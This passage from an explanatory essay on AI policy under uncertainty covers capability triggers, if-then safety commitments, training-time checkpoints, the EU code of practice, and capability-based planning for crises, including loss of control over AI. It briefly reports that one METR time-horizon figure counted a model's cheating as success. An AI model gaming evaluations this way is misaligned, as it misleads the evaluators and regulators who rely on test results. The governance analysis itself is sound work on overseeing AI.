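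A scenario is more useful if planners know how to recognize that it has begun. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments reconsider plans based on slow progress: an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

They also recommend different timing for different policies. Before a developer releases a model, security measures should respond to what the model can demonstrably do. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, but governments would have to start earlier on systems such as better unemployment insurance, which take years to set up.

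Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these signs as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI models have already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and policy changed little. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what it means when a model crosses one. Xavier, by contrast, wants public bodies to define if-then rules that take effect automatically, for example by restricting access to a model or suspending its use, but he has not tested the proposal.

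Automatic rules are harder to set aside under commercial pressure, but they need a measurement that everyone accepts. Suppose a government had set a trigger at a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. Only the highest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol would have set it off, and that value counted cheating as success. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that automatically starts a review within a fixed time and leaves the response to the reviewers.

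### Tests during training

Many developers have adopted "if-then commitments", which are promises to take specified safety or security measures if a model reaches a given dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues describe these commitments as a partial escape from prediction. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is one such capability threshold. The developer doesn't need to forecast when a model will reach the threshold, but it does need to test often enough to notice when one does.

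Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, dealt with this by requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. A checkpoint of this kind works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer decides when to test, what to measure, and which results will count as a warning. It sets the warning level below the dangerous level, because the model will improve before the next test.
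2. At the checkpoint, it saves a copy of the partly trained model, fine-tunes it on relevant tasks and tests it with good tools.
3. If the result is below the warning level, training continues. Otherwise the developer pauses, strengthens its security or finishes its safeguards first.

If checkpoints are too far apart, a developer can miss the warning signs of a jump in capability. Using fine-tuned models, Snell and colleagues could predict a jump up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on one task, but only 1.9 times ahead on another. A developer who tests each time compute increases fourfold could therefore predict the jump on the first task but miss the one on the second. Tests during pre-training can also miss abilities that appear only in post-training, so the developer needs checkpoints there too.

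The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for both forecasts and tests during development. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a trigger, and a developer can tell before training whether a run will reach it. The developer has a duty to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

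The code requires each developer to divide risks into measurable tiers and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so developers don't have to claim more certainty than they have.

The law firm Kennedys describes "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. Developers can define these points by training compute, time or stage of development, among other things. According to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, they must then complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the code for giving too little guidance on how to put its general requirements into practice, so the value of the checkpoints depends a good deal on how developers choose them.

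Developers must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think one has become inadequate. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest results, the time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, so the requirement to reassess early may matter more than the yearly deadline.

Governments cannot rely on developers' own triggers alone. Mengesha and colleagues report that published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition can also weaken the promised response. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic would slow down only if rivals took measures that it could verify.

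### Preparing for a crisis without predicting it

Even a trigger that works is of little use if nobody can carry out the response. The UK government ranked an influenza pandemic as its top national risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they proved ineffective against COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a reason to ask what a government must be able to do across many crises, instead of preparing in detail for the most likely one. Defence and emergency planners call this capability-based planning, where "capabilities" means those of governments, not AI models.

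The researchers tried the method on four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations, and ended up with 28 scenarios in total.

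They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For every scenario, they asked whether the action would be relevant, whether a competent government could do it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated the action's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

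The full table has 65 × 28 = 1,820 entries with up to five judgements each, so a single rater could have to make as many as 9,100 judgements. The team had time for only 13 of the 65 actions, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. The researchers did the rating themselves, although they recommend a large panel of experts. They also tried using language models as raters, but say those ratings would first need to be checked against experts' judgements.

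The pilot suggested that governments would need to prepare in advance for 12 of the 13 actions. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 also had no substitute, so a government could fail if it lacked just one of them.

The researchers compared several rules for choosing priorities. Getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most of them, so people could agree on what to do without agreeing on the probabilities, as with the staged plan. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

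This ranking is weak evidence about what governments should do first, because including the other 52 actions could change the order, and the researchers consider it tentative. It is better evidence that a small team can use the method. The method also does not specify when a government should invest in each action, so the triggers for investment must come from elsewhere.

### Hidden probabilities and extreme cases

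Critics can object that leaving out probabilities only hides them. Counting the scenarios in which a plan works gives every listed scenario the same weight and unlisted scenarios none. In an American set of 15 national planning scenarios, for example, twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. Mengesha and colleagues accept the point about their own work, and admit that most of their scenarios suit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. They reply that choosing the features in advance at least makes the bias visible. Planners can also recalculate the result with several sets of weights to see whether the preferred plan changes.

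Extreme cases can also determine which plan the minimax regret rule favours. Suppose a planner adds a third world to the worked example, in which the jump comes without warning. Preparing first still costs 3 and waiting still costs 10, but the staged plan costs 11, because the developer pays for the first stage and gets no protection. The staged plan's largest regret rises from 1 to 8, so the rule now favours preparing first, however unlikely the third world is.

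Adding an option can have the same effect, even if nobody would choose it. The two-world example could also include the option of cancelling the training run, which would cost 9 if progress is gradual and nothing if it jumps. The best possible cost in the jump world would then be 0, so the regrets of preparing first and the staged plan would both rise by 3 in that world. The staged plan's largest regret would become 4, while that of preparing first would stay at 3, so the rule would again lead to a different choice.

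Planners using RDM can reduce this problem by counting the futures in which a plan's regret stays acceptable, instead of looking only at the worst future. A rough probability helps even more. In the example with three worlds, if the chance of a jump with warning is 30%, the staged plan has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of a jump without warning is below 11%. The planner only needs to judge whether the chance of a jump without warning is above or below that threshold.

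That world is also the main difficulty for adaptive plans. A trigger can protect against a gradual rise or a jump with early signs, but if an ability appears between two tests, the response comes too late. Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Testing more often shortens the gap but cannot help if earlier results show no sign of the jump, as with sharp breaks in scaling curves. So the parts of a response that take longest to build should not wait for a trigger. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations would not be ready even if governments started now.

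Bayesians may ask what RDM adds, because they would also choose the staged plan if they put the probability of a jump anywhere between 14% and 67%. They can also simulate thousands of futures and check how much the answer depends on their probabilities.

RDM is more useful when several parties have to agree. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy. They can also attack the choice of scenarios, but planners can respond by adding the opponents' scenarios to the test. It is much harder to combine two incompatible forecasts into one that both sides accept.

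### When to forecast and buy more data

The worked example also shows how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose a test could perfectly predict whether the training run will bring a jump. The developer would wait if progress would be gradual, at a cost of 0, and prepare first if there would be a jump, at a cost of 3. Its expected cost would be 3p. Without the test, the staged plan costs 1 + 3p, so the test is worth 1 for any p between 14% and 67%, and less outside that range. A real test would make mistakes, so it would be worth less than a perfect one.

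Without the staged plan, the same perfect test would be worth at most 2.1, when the chance of a jump is 30%. At that probability, preparing first and waiting would each cost 3 on average, compared with 0.9 with the test. Forecasts are more valuable to people who have no flexible option, such as those who must either build a laboratory or not.

Ordinary forecasting is better when people accept the model and lack only some of its inputs. A developer that wants to predict the loss of its next model should tune its small models properly and extrapolate, since the scaling equation has predicted loss well and the extra runs take little compute compared with the large one. A full RDM analysis would add little. Ordinary forecasting is also better for short-term predictions that people can check often and for decisions that are easy to reverse.

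More data are also worth collecting if they can arrive in time to change the decision. For example, figures for planned training runs could change the decision of a government that would act only if effective compute grew by more than a certain amount.

Planners who choose an adaptive plan still need forecasters, but partly to answer different questions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to tell governments which indicators to watch and whether a higher score reflects a real gain in ability. They also recommend conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance. In the worked example, the developer would learn more from an estimate of how often its tests would give enough warning than from a more exact probability of a jump.
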